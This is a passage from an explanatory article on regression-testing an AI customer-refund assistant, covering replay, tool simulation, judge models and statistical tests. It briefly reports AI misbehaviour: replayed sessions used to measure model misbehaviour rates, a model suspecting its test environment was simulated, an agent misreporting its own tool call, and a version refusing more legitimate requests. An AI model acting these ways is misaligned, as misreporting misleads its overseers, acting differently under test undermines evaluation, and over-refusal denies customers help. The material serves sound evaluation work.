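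The same problem arises in test factoring, a technique that Saff and Ernst introduced for ordinary programs. *Automatic Test Factoring for Java* (Saff, Artzi and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of a payroll calculator that depends on a slow database. The tool records every call from the calculator to the database, with its arguments and result. In later tests, a stand-in replaces the database. It checks that each call matches the next recorded call and, if so, returns the recorded result. If the method name, an argument or the order of the calls has changed, the stand-in raises a ReplayException.

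A ReplayException means that the new code no longer uses the database as the old code did, so the recording cannot be used to check whether the result is right. The test has neither passed nor failed, and the developer has to run the full test with the real database, which also produces a new recording.

Saff and colleagues tried this on Daikon, a large Java program. For changes that developers had finished and submitted, it cut the average test time from 8.8 minutes to 0.8. For code that developers were still editing, it made errors slower to find, because half-finished code often departed from the recording and the full test had to run anyway. One developer would have waited 14 seconds instead of 9 for the first failure, and another 64 instead of 50. Tests that eventually failed were much more likely than tests that passed to raise a ReplayException, which signals a departure from the recording,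 so a departure is at least a hint of a problem. Saff (2005) suggests in his project slides, *Test Factoring*, that these exceptions may be useful when they are surprising.

Saff and colleagues also proposed making the stand-in more tolerant by letting it accept calls to unrelated objects in a different order and ignore extra or missing calls that only read data. This suits the refund assistant well, because looking up an order twice does no harm, whereas a second call to `pay_refund` would pay the customer twice.

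Language models depart from recordings more readily than ordinary code does, because even an unchanged assistant may make a different tool call on another run. The shop should therefore count departures for both versions. If the current assistant departs from the recording in 6 per cent of replays and the candidate does so in 40 per cent, the candidate uses its tools differently, which is useful to know before grading any refunds.

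### A lookup with a new argument

Suppose `look_up_order` has always had an optional argument that adds any earlier refunds to the result, but the recorded assistant never used it. In June, the shop replays the leaking kettle on a candidate that calls `look_up_order("48213", include_refunds=True)`. On 14 March, when the customer wrote, there had been no earlier refund, so the right decision is still to approve £37.95. What the candidate does will depend on how the replay answers the call:

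| Source of the answer | What the candidate receives | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded responses, exact match required | Nothing, because the call is not in the recording | The replay stops without a verdict |
| Recorded responses, matched by order number only | The March order, with no refund history | Approval, or a delay because the history is missing |
| Live database | The order, with the refund paid in March | A refusal, which looks like a regression |
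| Database restored to 14 March | The order, with an empty refund history | Approval of £37.95 |
| A model that simulates the tool | A believable order, probably with an empty history | Probably approval of £37.95 |

Exact matching takes few resources and never gives misleading results, but it loses the cases where the candidate behaves differently, which the shop most wants to see. If the shop drops those cases from its results, the two versions will look more alike than they are.

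Matching by order number keeps more cases, but the candidate gets the response to a different query from the one it sent. It might reasonably treat a missing refund history as a database fault and pass the customer to a person. The test would then record a delay that no real customer would experience.

Live tools return data from June, when the replay runs, instead of from the day of the recorded case. They are also dangerous, because a candidate that approves the refund would pay out another £37.95. Williams and colleagues rule out live tools because an unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Read-only access removes this danger but still returns June's data.

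A restored database is the most faithful choice here because the real look-up code runs on data from the right day and can handle queries that nobody made at the time. The shop needs a copy of the order table from each day it recorded, which most shops could probably get from their backups. The shop cannot restore systems that belong to others, such as a courier's tracking page.

A simulated tool can answer any call, including one to the courier, but its answer is a guess when the recording doesn't contain the information. Suppose this customer had already received a refund for the kettle. The live assistant would have paid again in March because it never checked the refund history. The candidate does check, but the simulator has only the recorded order to work from, so it returns an empty refund history and the candidate pays again too. The test would show no difference between the versions,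 although in real use the candidate's extra check would have prevented the mistake.

The shop could also combine these methods, using the recorded answer when the call matches exactly, the restored database when it doesn't, and a simulator only for outside services. It should store the source of each answer with the result, so that anyone investigating a failure can see whether it depended on a simulated answer.

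### Making simulated tools believable

Coding agent sessions are hard to simulate because a single session can involve hundreds of tool calls, many of which change files that later calls depend on. Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 staff sessions recorded with GPT-5.4, using GPT-5.5 to redo the final turn of each one and GPT-5.4 to simulate the tools.

The simulator had access to the original session, so it could repeat a recorded answer when the new call was identical and adapt it when the call was similar. It could also run commands in the restored code and search a database of calls and responses from other sessions for examples of a given tool's normal output. It had read-only access to network services.

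To measure realism, Williams and colleagues showed another model the start of a session with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. Without the extra help, the judge chose the simulated ending 11.6 per cent of the time. With all four kinds of help, it did so 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Each kind of help improved realism by itself, and the gains seemed to add together.

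A believable answer can be wrong, as with the kettle's refund history. A better check is whether the simulation reproduces known rates of misbehaviour. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in real use, and OpenAI describes the differences as just about within the error bars.

Later models have scored lower than 49.5 per cent. The judge picked the simulated session as the real one 42 per cent of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI used a newer judge for both, so the scores may be lower because that judge is better at spotting simulations. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested Astra on simulated cybersecurity tasks in which other models simulated all the tools. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra often considered that its environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in it.

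Some evidence suggests that these agent simulations predict real behaviour. The replay showed more serious misbehaviour for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of a similar size when it monitored its staff's actual use of the model. Some of the replayed sessions came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made this an easier test than forecasting from the old model's sessions alone.

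### Replaying part of a run

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) observes that developers often inspect an agent's recorded steps while debugging but rarely turn what they check into automated tests. Several groups proposed tools for doing so in 2026.

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes a system for an agent at Oracle that investigates computer failures. Its mock replay feature gives a new model or prompt the recorded tool results and compares the new conclusions with the original ones. A team could use this to test a new prompt on 200 past incidents without touching a live system. Vispute and Kadam have not yet published a full evaluation.

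They did find a problem with building stand-ins from an agent's own account of what it did. Their agent reported searching the Montreal region when the call it sent was for Ashburn. A stand-in built from that report would be set up for a call the agent never made. Their system therefore logs each tool call independently of the agent and compares the log with the agent's report.

Testing a model upgrade requires a live model and recorded or restored tools, whereas testing a repaired tool requires the live tool and the model's recorded output. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) lets a developer choose which steps of a recorded run to execute again and which to take from the recording, a method called cut-point replay. In one of its six example incidents, an agent uses the order number instead of the price as the refund amount, which for the kettle might mean a refund of £48,213. The repaired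 tool rejects any refund above a fixed limit. The test takes the model's faulty request from the recording, runs the new tool on it, and checks that the tool rejects it.

If the test also used the tool's recorded answer, it would return the faulty refund even after someone had repaired the tool. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) similarly replaces only the model with fixed responses.

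Chronicle's check for departures is looser than Saff and colleagues'. It counts how many times the agent reaches each recorded step and raises an error if the count differs from the original run. It would miss two steps that had swapped places. It would apparently also miss the candidate's new argument to `look_up_order`, because the first lookup in the replay receives the first recorded answer.

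Chawla and Koul made 192 small deliberate errors in the repaired tools. Their tests caught 51, including every error that let the recorded harmful action through, while tests that replayed every step from the recording caught none. Another 31 errors changed only details that the tests were designed to ignore. No test built from these recordings could have caught the remaining 110, because each recording holds one input and those errors make no difference for that input. The six incidents were small and used fixed responses in place of real models, so the results show that the mechanism works but not how often it would catch faults in a real agent.

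## Choosing what each test compares

After a replay, the shop needs a rule for deciding whether the new result agrees with the recorded one. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* points out that the rule has to allow for legitimate variation and still detect real failures.

Suppose a customer asks how long she has to report a fault. The assistant's recorded reply is "We can refund a faulty item if you report the fault within 30 days of delivery." One new version replies, "If something turns out to be faulty, tell us within 30 days of delivery and you'll get your money back." Another repeats the recorded reply but changes 30 days to 13. The first change is harmless, but the second could cost her a refund, because if she finds a fault on day 20 she may not report it. All three replies come with the same structured result, with no decision and no amount, since she hasn't asked for money yet.

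Here is how eight comparisons, roughly from strictest to loosest, would treat the two new replies:

| What the test compares | Harmless rewording | "13 days" |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Fails | Fails |
| Text with dates and order numbers replaced | Fails | Fails, unless the rule also replaces "30" and "13" |
| Decision, amount and tool calls | Passes | Passes |
| Format: valid JSON with every required field | Passes | Passes |
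| A property: any time limit in the reply also appears in the returns policy | Passes | Fails |
| A relation: the same question in other words gets the same time limit | Passes | Passes if the assistant repeats its mistake |
| Similarity to the recorded reply | May fail | Probably passes |
| A judge model's answer to "Does the reply give the right time limit?" | Should pass | Should fail |

Only the property check and the judge model (a language model that grades another model's output) give the right result for both replies. A test can also run code that the system has written or compare rates over many outputs, but neither method suits a single piece of prose.

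### Fields, formats and properties

Comparing selected fields takes little compute and works well for the parts of a result that other software acts on. If an agent changes records, the test can also compare the final state of the database. τ-bench, a public benchmark in which agents serve simulated shop and airline customers, checks that the database ends in the right state and that the agent's replies contain required strings (Chen, *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, 2026). The agent can word the rest of its replies freely. Requiring the string "30 days" would catch the wrong reply here, but it would also reject a reply that says "thirty days".

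Format rules matter most when the model changes. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, and ran each prompt three to five times. Functions for authentication and database queries stayed fairly stable, but structured output changed more. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an extra layer of metadata, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 changed the type of error their code raised, and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python. A program that expects the old format could stop working after any of these changes, even though a person might not mind them.

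On a prompt with missing data, Haiku 3.5 produced the JSON, while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned empty JSON because of security concerns. Empty JSON is still valid, so a rule that checks only validity would pass it. The shop's rule should also require a decision and an amount.

This was a small manual study. Chishti and colleagues worked through Claude's web interface, which hides exact versions and settings, and they don't give counts for each kind of change. They also saw a database function from Sonnet 4 pass every test one day and fail one the next. They suspect an unannounced update, but ordinary run-to-run variation could explain it too. The study gives a useful list of things to test for, but it doesn't show how common they are.

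Properties go further than format rules because they concern content. For example, the assistant must never refund more than the customer paid, and must never call `pay_refund` before `look_up_order`. These rules don't depend on the recorded answer, so they still work after a price changes. But they only catch mistakes that somebody anticipated. If the returns policy also allowed 14 days for unwanted goods, a reply that wrongly gave 14 days for faulty goods would pass a rule that any time limit in a reply must appear in the policy.

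### Running generated code

If an AI system writes code, the best way to compare its outputs is usually to run them, because two programs can look quite different and do the same thing. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes a regression-testing tool that does this. The current model and its possible replacement each write ten programs per task, across many tasks. The tool then runs every program against the task's unit tests, scans it for problems such as syntax errors, and compares the programs' speed and memory use on tasks that both models solved.

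A team shouldn't rely on a single score, because a newer model can still improve on one kind of task and get worse on another. Abbassi and colleagues found this with models that are now old. When they compared GPT-3.5-turbo with the newer GPT-4o, the share of incorrect programs fell by 4 percentage points on 164 algorithmic tasks but rose by 12 points on 1,140 tasks that required software libraries. On the library tasks, missing imports or declarations rose by 52 points. Some of the extra failures were probably easy to repair, since a missing import can crash a program whose logic is sound. The cheaper GPT-4o-mini produced more correct programs than GPT-4o on both sets of tasks, but its programs were significantly slower on 80 per cent of the algorithmic ones.

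Abbassi and colleagues also tested whether a judge model could replace running the code. They gave GPT-4o-mini 3,280 programs with their unit tests and asked whether each program was correct. It returned a usable verdict on 3,226 and identified only 40 per cent of the incorrect programs. It rejected one correct program after wrongly claiming that neither "grunt" nor "prune" contains "run". The programs came from two versions of a model, and the judge's verdicts made the newer version look 3 points worse, although the unit tests showed it was 2 points better. The researchers had deliberately chosen versions of similar quality, and today's judges are much stronger, but running the unit tests would have given the right answer whichever judge was available.

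### Relations between answers

Even when nobody knows the right answer to a request, testers may know how the answers to two requests should be related. Checking that relationship is called metamorphic testing. For example, changing the customer's name shouldn't change the refund, and a customer who reports a fault on day 31 shouldn't get a better decision than one who reports it on day 29. Ma and colleagues suggest giving a model 100 descriptions of the same programming task in different words and expecting it to write correct code for at least 95 of them.

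This comparison needs no recorded answer, and it can expose unfair treatment that a test of one request would miss. But an assistant can satisfy the relation while being consistently wrong, for example by always telling customers they have 13 days.

### Why similarity scores fail

A similarity score meant to allow for rewording can rate a wrong answer higher than a harmless rewording. Jaccard similarity, the simplest kind, divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number that appear in either. The wrong reply, with 13 days, shares 15 of 17 words with the recorded one, a score of 0.88. The harmless rewording shares 7 of 29, a score of 0.24, so any threshold that accepts it also accepts the wrong reply.

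Most tools use embeddings instead. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings tend to get similar lists. The tool then calculates the cosine similarity of two lists *a* and *b*:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

This is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. The rewording would score better on this measure than on shared words, because embedding models can give related phrases such as "refund" and "money back" similar lists. But the wrong reply would probably score higher than the rewording. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example in which adding "very well" to a long sentence about funding lowered the similarity to 0.96, while negating the sentence lowered it only to 0.98.

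Embedding models are particularly weak at handling numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two possible answers that differed only in the number. The models placed the right answer closer to the question 54 per cent of the time on average, and 52.5 per cent of the time for two-digit whole numbers. Guessing would give 50 per cent. This task is harder than noticing that 30 has become 13, because the model has to relate the number to a condition, but the results suggest that embeddings contain little information about what numbers mean.

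Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a similarity check already in use. The check was meant to stop an AI system from changing an instruction's meaning when rewriting it, and raised an alarm if the cosine similarity fell below 0.60. Frias gave the check 56 edits that changed the meaning, and it caught none. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" in an instruction about chest pain scored 0.96.

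A stricter threshold would not have helped, because the harmful edits scored between 0.83 and nearly 1, while 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99. Edits that changed a quantity were among the hardest to tell from faithful rewrites. In one of the two sets of examples, these edits scored closer to the original than the faithful rewrites did in about 93 per cent of comparisons.

Frias had only a few examples, all from one project. The best embedding models he tried could often tell a reversal from a paraphrase when both shared the same number of words with the original. In ordinary use, though, a reversal usually changes one word and a paraphrase changes most of them, and putting the best of these models into the check did not fix it. A shop could still use similarity to decide which replies a person should read first, but similarity shouldn't decide whether a test passes or fails.

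### How reliable judge models are

A judge model can apply rules that are hard to program. The shop gives it the customer's question, the returns policy, the new reply and a rubric, which is a written list of requirements. The judge then checks whether the reply meets each requirement.

The best AI judges are now about as accurate as people at deciding whether a requirement has been met. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 yes-or-no requirements that people had already labelled. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of met requirements that the judge accepted and the share of unmet ones that it rejected. On research reports, the best model scored 94.7 per cent, while human labellers averaged 94.5 per cent against the final labels. On the much longer records of coding agents,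 a different model led with 89.4 per cent, while human labellers averaged 90.5 per cent. For requirements about dates and numbers, such as the 30-day limit, the best judge scored 93.8 per cent.

A judge's errors may be mostly in one direction. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports a judge that marked 10.4 per cent of missing elements as present but only 0.1 per cent of present elements as missing. Five of its 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting a few lines might have fixed much of the problem. In *SLMJury* (2026), accepting wrong answers accounted for 60 to 65 per cent of the errors of the three best small judges. But Peng and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was too strict with coding agents, often treating optional steps as compulsory. The shop therefore has to measure whether its own judge is more often too lenient or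 too strict.

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same pair of responses. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to choose the better of two responses, 50 times for each of 29 pairs. On average, 13.6 per cent of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict for that pair. The test was hard because the responses in each pair were close in quality and their order varied between trials. Some of the disagreement came from the order.

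Order affects stronger judges too. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7 per cent of its verdicts when the two responses were swapped. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges and found that the bias varied greatly. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose each position almost equally often, but Qwen 3 8B chose one of them about 69 per cent of the time. Qwen was also among the most consistent judges when it saw the same pair again, so repeating a test would not have revealed the bias.

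For a regression test, grading each reply separately against the rubric is usually better than asking the judge which reply is better. The order of the replies then can't affect the result, and a new reply that is as good as the old one can pass without having to be better. Each requirement should have its own call to the judge if the shop can afford it. When Peng and colleagues put four or five requirements into one call about a coding agent, every judge they tested became less accurate, often by more than 10 points. They also found that taking the majority of three to five votes helped. Voting removes random variation but not mistakes the judge makes every time, and in one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, five votes raised a weak judge's accuracy only from 46.3 to 48.2 per cent.

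### Rates over many outputs

The loosest comparison is of how often something happens across repeated runs, rather than of individual replies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests running a task 10 to 50 times and setting a minimum success rate, such as 80 per cent for a task that should succeed 90 per cent of the time. For safety-critical tasks, it recommends requiring success on every run, although even 50 successes don't prove that the assistant never fails.

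Rates work well for behaviour that varies between runs, such as the decision about the badly fitting kettle lid. But an overall rate can stay the same while one kind of mistake replaces another. Chishti and colleagues therefore suggest a separate threshold for each kind of risk, for example over 95 per cent for database code and 100 per cent for format. They say they chose their own thresholds by intuition.

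### Measuring false alarms and misses

Before relying on a comparison, the shop should find out how often that comparison is wrong. To measure false alarms, it can replay 20 recorded cases 10 times each on the unchanged assistant and compare the 200 new results with the recordings. Somebody should read the failures, because some may be real mistakes by the assistant rather than false alarms.

To measure misses, the shop needs results that it knows are wrong. It can use past incidents, and it can plant mistakes in good replies by changing a time limit, leaving out a delivery charge or promising a refund that the assistant never made. Suppose it prepares 50 of these and gets the following results (the numbers are invented for illustration):

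| Comparison | False alarms, out of 200 | Misses, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 188 (94%) | 0 (0%) |
| Decision, amount and tool calls | 4 (2%) | 30 (60%) |
| The same fields, plus properties | 6 (3%) | 12 (24%) |
| Cosine similarity of at least 0.90 | 24 (12%) | 41 (82%) |
| Judge model with a rubric | 10 (5%) | 10 (20%) |
| Fields, properties and judge; any failure counts | 15 (7.5%) | 4 (8%) |

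Full-text comparison catches every mistake but is useless because it nearly always fails, even when the output is acceptable. Similarity catches fewer mistakes than the judge and raises more false alarms, so there is no reason to choose it. Combining the fields, properties and judge catches the most mistakes of the practical options, but somebody has to read more false alarms. If an update broke 5 of 500 cases, the combination would probably catch four or five of them and raise about 37 false alarms. False alarms can become the main problem in practice. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes an educational AI system whose judge raised so many false alarms that the team began running the same judge several times on each item.

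A single score can summarise both kinds of error. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) planted out-of-date clauses in answers about documents and paired each with a correct answer. Its score was the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, so a judge that flagged everything would score zero. It counted a catch only if the judge gave the right reason. This rule suits the shop, because a judge that rejects the 13-day reply for being impolite has missed the mistake.

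The planted mistakes should include small edits that change the meaning, and the harmless examples should include complete rewrites. Ideally, someone other than the author of the comparison should write both. Frias tried to repair the similarity check by adding word overlap. The revised check had a balanced accuracy of 75 per cent on the first set of examples, but only 53 per cent, barely better than guessing, on a set from a separate writing session.

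The code that makes the comparison can have bugs too. To work out the right final state, τ-bench's scorer carries out the correct actions in the same database that the agent has been using and doesn't undo them. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own score, because the scorer saves the agent's result first. But Chen's software scored each conversation again after it ended, when the database already contained the results of the correct actions. It recorded a success rate of 94.3 per cent over 4,320 conversations. After Chen corrected the error, the rate was 65.5 per cent, and a different agent ranked first.

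Chen then planted 21 faults in the scorer to test whether simple checks would detect them. For example, the checks required that an agent that does nothing fail and that the reference solution and an accepted alternative spelling pass. Across three versions of the test environment, the checks caught 54 of the 57 combinations of fault and version in which the fault demonstrably changed the scorer's behaviour, and they raised no alarm on the correct scorer. They could not detect a scorer that was too lenient about numbers, a fault that would let it accept 13 days when the correct answer was 30.

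### When the judge changes

A team that replaces its judge can easily mistake the effect for a change in the assistant. Suppose 4 per cent of the assistant's replies contain a mistake, and the judge has the error rates in the table, so it catches 80 per cent of mistakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of good replies. It will flag

0.80 × 4% + 0.05 × 96% = 8%

of all replies. If the shop switches to a judge that catches just as many mistakes but wrongly flags 10 per cent of good replies, the figure rises to 12.8 per cent. The assistant appears to have become much worse, although it hasn't changed at all.

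Choosing an equally accurate judge doesn't solve this. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16 to 21 per cent, so each judge would flag different replies. Changing the judge's prompt can have a similar effect. Peng and colleagues also found that asking for a stricter or more flexible reading of the requirements changed a judge's score by between −9.2 and +11.8 points. Yagubyan found that even rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases he tested.

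The shop should therefore keep the judge's exact version, prompt and settings unchanged, along with the code that reads its verdicts. It should also save the judge's full response. Yang and colleagues learned this from an experiment in which judges debated each other. Their program recorded a vote for the first response whenever it couldn't read a judge's opening verdict. They couldn't tell how often this had happened because they hadn't saved the full responses.

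Suppliers retire judge models as well as the models they grade. When a judge is retired, the shop can use the new judge to grade the saved replies from both the old and the new assistant, so that any difference in grades comes from the assistants. It should also measure false alarms and misses again for the new judge.

If the shop knows the judge's error rates, it can use them to estimate the true rate of mistakes from the flagged rate. A flagged rate of 8 per cent gives (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 4 per cent. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a more careful method that builds these error rates into the estimate. When mistakes are rare, the simple correction is sensitive to small errors in those rates. If the judge actually flags 6 per cent of good replies rather than 5, the estimate falls from 4 to 2.7 per cent.

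### Comparing refusals

Wording is an especially poor guide to safety behaviour. Suppose the leaking kettle has burned a customer's hand, and she asks the refund assistant whether to burst the blister. The recorded reply is "I'm sorry, I can't give medical advice. Please ask a pharmacist or doctor." A new version might say, "That sounds painful. A pharmacist can tell you how to treat it, and I can help with your refund." This is at least as good, but a test that looks for "I can't" would fail it. The test would also pass a worse reply, such as "I'm sorry, I can't give medical advice, but most people just burst it."

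Some refusals contain no words, like the empty JSON that Chishti and colleagues received. Others refuse correctly but break another instruction. In an example from Peng and colleagues, a coding assistant had a hidden rule against revealing secret keys and an instruction not to mention the rule. When a user asked for a key, the assistant refused but named the rule. The judge wrongly decided that the assistant had kept its instructions private, because the assistant had protected the key.

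It is better to compare what the assistant did. In the burn example, the rubric can score separately whether the reply gave medical advice, whether it directed the customer to suitable help, and whether it revealed anything private. If the customer requests a forbidden action, such as sending a refund to a stranger's account, the test can check the tool calls and the payment log exactly. Zhou likewise recommends making refusal or redirection of out-of-scope requests an explicit target, with separate tests for each kind of risk.

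The suite also needs ordinary requests that resemble the forbidden ones, because an assistant can score better on forbidden requests by refusing too much. Suppose the current version refuses 98 of 100 requests that it should refuse and 3 of 100 that it should help with. A new version refuses all 100 of the first group and 15 of the second. It gives two fewer harmful replies but refuses 12 more legitimate requests. A suite made up only of forbidden requests would show the improvement and leave out the added refusals.

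## Deciding whether a difference is a regression

Suppose the shop has chosen its comparison, and each of its 400 recorded cases either passes or fails. The candidate fails some cases that the baseline passed. Before treating these failures as regressions, the shop needs to know how many cases would change result between two runs of the baseline.

A single flip from pass to fail is weak evidence of a regression. If every case passes with probability 0.9, the chance that a case passes on one run and fails on the next is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 per cent. Over 400 cases, an unchanged system would therefore produce about 36 flips from pass to fail and another 36 from fail to pass.

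Real suites usually flip less than this, because most cases nearly always pass or nearly always fail. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, put 25,282 benchmark questions to the open model Llama 3.1 8B twice with exactly the same command. About 330 answers (1.31 per cent) changed between right and wrong, while the overall score moved by 0.02 points. Moving the model to different chips or serving it with different software flipped up to 2.8 per cent of answers. None of these changes should affect the model's quality, so a rule that blocks a release after any flip would block nearly every release.

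The shop can measure its own rate by running the whole suite twice on the baseline, with the judge and settings it will use for the candidate. The result will then include the judge's inconsistency as well as the assistant's.

### Counting flips in both directions

A worse version should lose more cases than it gains. The statistician Quinn McNemar published a test of this in 1947. Suppose the shop runs each case once on each version and gets these results:

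| | Candidate passes | Candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline passes | 336 | 24 |
| Baseline fails | 10 | 30 |

The candidate has lost 24 cases and gained 10, a net loss of 14 cases or 3.5 points. McNemar's test ignores the 366 cases where both versions got the same result. If the versions were equally good, each of the 34 flips would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 10 is

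*p* = 2 × P(*X* ≥ 24) ≈ 0.024

where *X* is the number of heads in 34 tosses. This is below the usual limit of 0.05, so the shop has fairly good evidence that the candidate is worse on cases like these. Kübler and colleagues count only splits in the harmful direction, which halves the p-value to 0.012. A team should choose between these two versions of the test before it sees the results.

Both versions faced the same easy and hard cases, so their pass rates share much of their uncertainty, which cancels out in a case-by-case comparison. Comparing the two pass rates, 90 and 86.5 per cent, as if they came from separate sets of cases would be a mistake. It would give a p-value of about 0.12, and the shop might well release the candidate. Kübler and colleagues estimate that, for typical compressed models, ignoring the pairing makes the uncertainty look about 2.2 times as large as it is.

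The same net loss is harder to detect when more cases flip. If 43 cases had gone from pass to fail and 29 from fail to pass, the p-value would be about 0.13. With only 34 flips, a suite of 400 cases has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true fall of 4 points. Kübler and colleagues detected a fall of 0.3 points in a larger Llama model, but they used more than 20,000 cases.

The number of flips alone is a poor guide to whether a difference is a regression. Kübler and colleagues tested two compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B, which store some of the model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory and time. One flipped 8.7 per cent of the answers and the other 9.0 per cent. The first was no less accurate than the original, while the second lost 0.79 points of accuracy, with a p-value of about 0.00002. A rule that allowed at most 5 per cent of answers to flip would have rejected both.

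### Testing a single case

McNemar's test doesn't identify which of the 24 lost cases the candidate has really broken. Some of them would probably have failed on another run of the baseline too. To judge one case, the shop has to run it many times on each version. If the pass rate falls from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the number of runs needed on each version is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

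The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real fall at 80 per cent. Detecting a fall from 95 to 80 per cent takes about 75 runs on each version, and detecting a fall from 95 to 90 per cent takes about 430.

*Beyond the Mean* (2026) adapts the Reliable Change Index to this problem. Clinical psychologists use the index to decide whether a patient's score has changed by more than the measurement error. It divides the change by its standard error and counts the change as reliable if the result exceeds 1.96. Suppose a case passes 19 of 20 runs on the baseline. If it passes 16 of 20 on the candidate, the ratio is about 1.5, so the fall could easily be chance. If it passes 13, the ratio is about 2.6, so the fall counts as reliable.

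Running all 400 cases 75 times on both versions would take 60,000 runs. The shop can reuse the baseline's half in later comparisons, but 30,000 runs for each candidate is still a lot. It could instead run every case once and then repeat only the 24 that went from pass to fail, which takes 3,600 more runs. The shop should leave the first result out of the final count, because it chose these cases based on that result.

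This shortcut finds broken cases but misses most weakened ones. A case that used to pass 95 per cent of the time and now always fails will almost certainly appear among the flips. If its pass rate has instead fallen to 80 per cent, it has a 19 per cent chance of appearing there (0.95 × 0.20).

### Many tests and related cases

If the shop tests 400 cases separately at the 5 per cent level, it should expect about 20 false alarms from an unchanged assistant. Holm's method corrects for this by sorting the p-values and comparing the smallest with 0.05/400, the next with 0.05/399, and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its limit. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the whole suite to at most 5 per cent, but it makes real falls harder to detect. Detecting the fall from 95 to 80 per cent at the strictest limit would take about 200 runs on each version instead of 75.

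Related cases cause a different problem. If the suite contains ten versions of the leaking-kettle complaint, one mistake about delivery charges may break all ten, and McNemar's test will count ten separate pieces of evidence. For groups of *m* cases whose results have a correlation of *ρ*, a suite of *n* cases is worth only about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.3, 400 cases are worth about 108. A simple remedy is to give each group one vote, then count how many groups got worse and how many got better.

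### Stopping early

Teams often run a few tests, check the p-value and run more if it isn't significant. A team that checks five times at equal intervals and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 has about a 14 per cent chance of a false alarm.

Sequential tests allow a team to check after every run without this problem. The standard one, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, keeps a running score of which of two pass rates fits the results better. Suppose the shop knows that the baseline passes a case 95 per cent of the time, and it wants to detect a fall to 80 per cent. Each pass changes the score by

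ln(0.80 / 0.95) ≈ −0.17

and each failure changes it by

ln(0.20 / 0.05) ≈ +1.39

The shop accepts the candidate if the score reaches −2.25 and rejects it if the score reaches 2.89. These limits give roughly a 5 per cent chance of rejecting a sound version and a 10 per cent chance of accepting one whose pass rate has fallen to 80 per cent. Fourteen passes in a row are enough to accept the candidate, and three failures in a row to reject it. The test takes about 20 runs on average, compared with about 34 for a fixed-size test of the same question. Both figures are well below 75, mainly because the shop already knows the baseline's pass rate.

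*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) includes this test in a framework for AI agents, where repeated runs are especially expensive. At $5 to $15 per run, testing 50 scenarios 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for every regression check. In experiments with four models on shopping, customer support and coding tasks, the sequential test stopped after 22 runs instead of 100, or 78 per cent fewer. But the agents passed every time, and less reliable agents would usually need more runs.

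AgentAssay can also reduce each run to a "fingerprint", a list of numbers such as how often the agent used each tool and how many steps it took. It then tests whether the average fingerprint has changed. Bhardwaj reports that fingerprints detected changes 86 per cent of the time and pass/fail tests never did. This comparison is misleading because the pass rate stayed at 100 per cent, so there was no fall for a pass/fail test to detect. Experiments with deliberate regressions were still in preparation. A changed fingerprint may be a useful hint, but somebody still has to decide whether the new behaviour is worse.

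The paper's largest claimed saving, 100 per cent, comes from analysing stored runs instead of making new ones. Bhardwaj acknowledges that this can't replace new runs of a changed agent. A team can halve the cost of a comparison by reusing the baseline's stored runs, but it still has to run the candidate.

All these calculations assume that runs are independent. Bhardwaj warns that a supplier may return a cached answer to a repeated request, in which case 20 runs provide only one independent result. The supplier may also update the model partway through the test. The shop can limit this second risk by alternating between baseline and candidate and finishing the test quickly.

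### Finding no regression and ruling one out

Finding no significant loss doesn't show that there is no loss. With only five cases, McNemar's two-sided test can't give a p-value below 0.0625, even if the candidate breaks all five.

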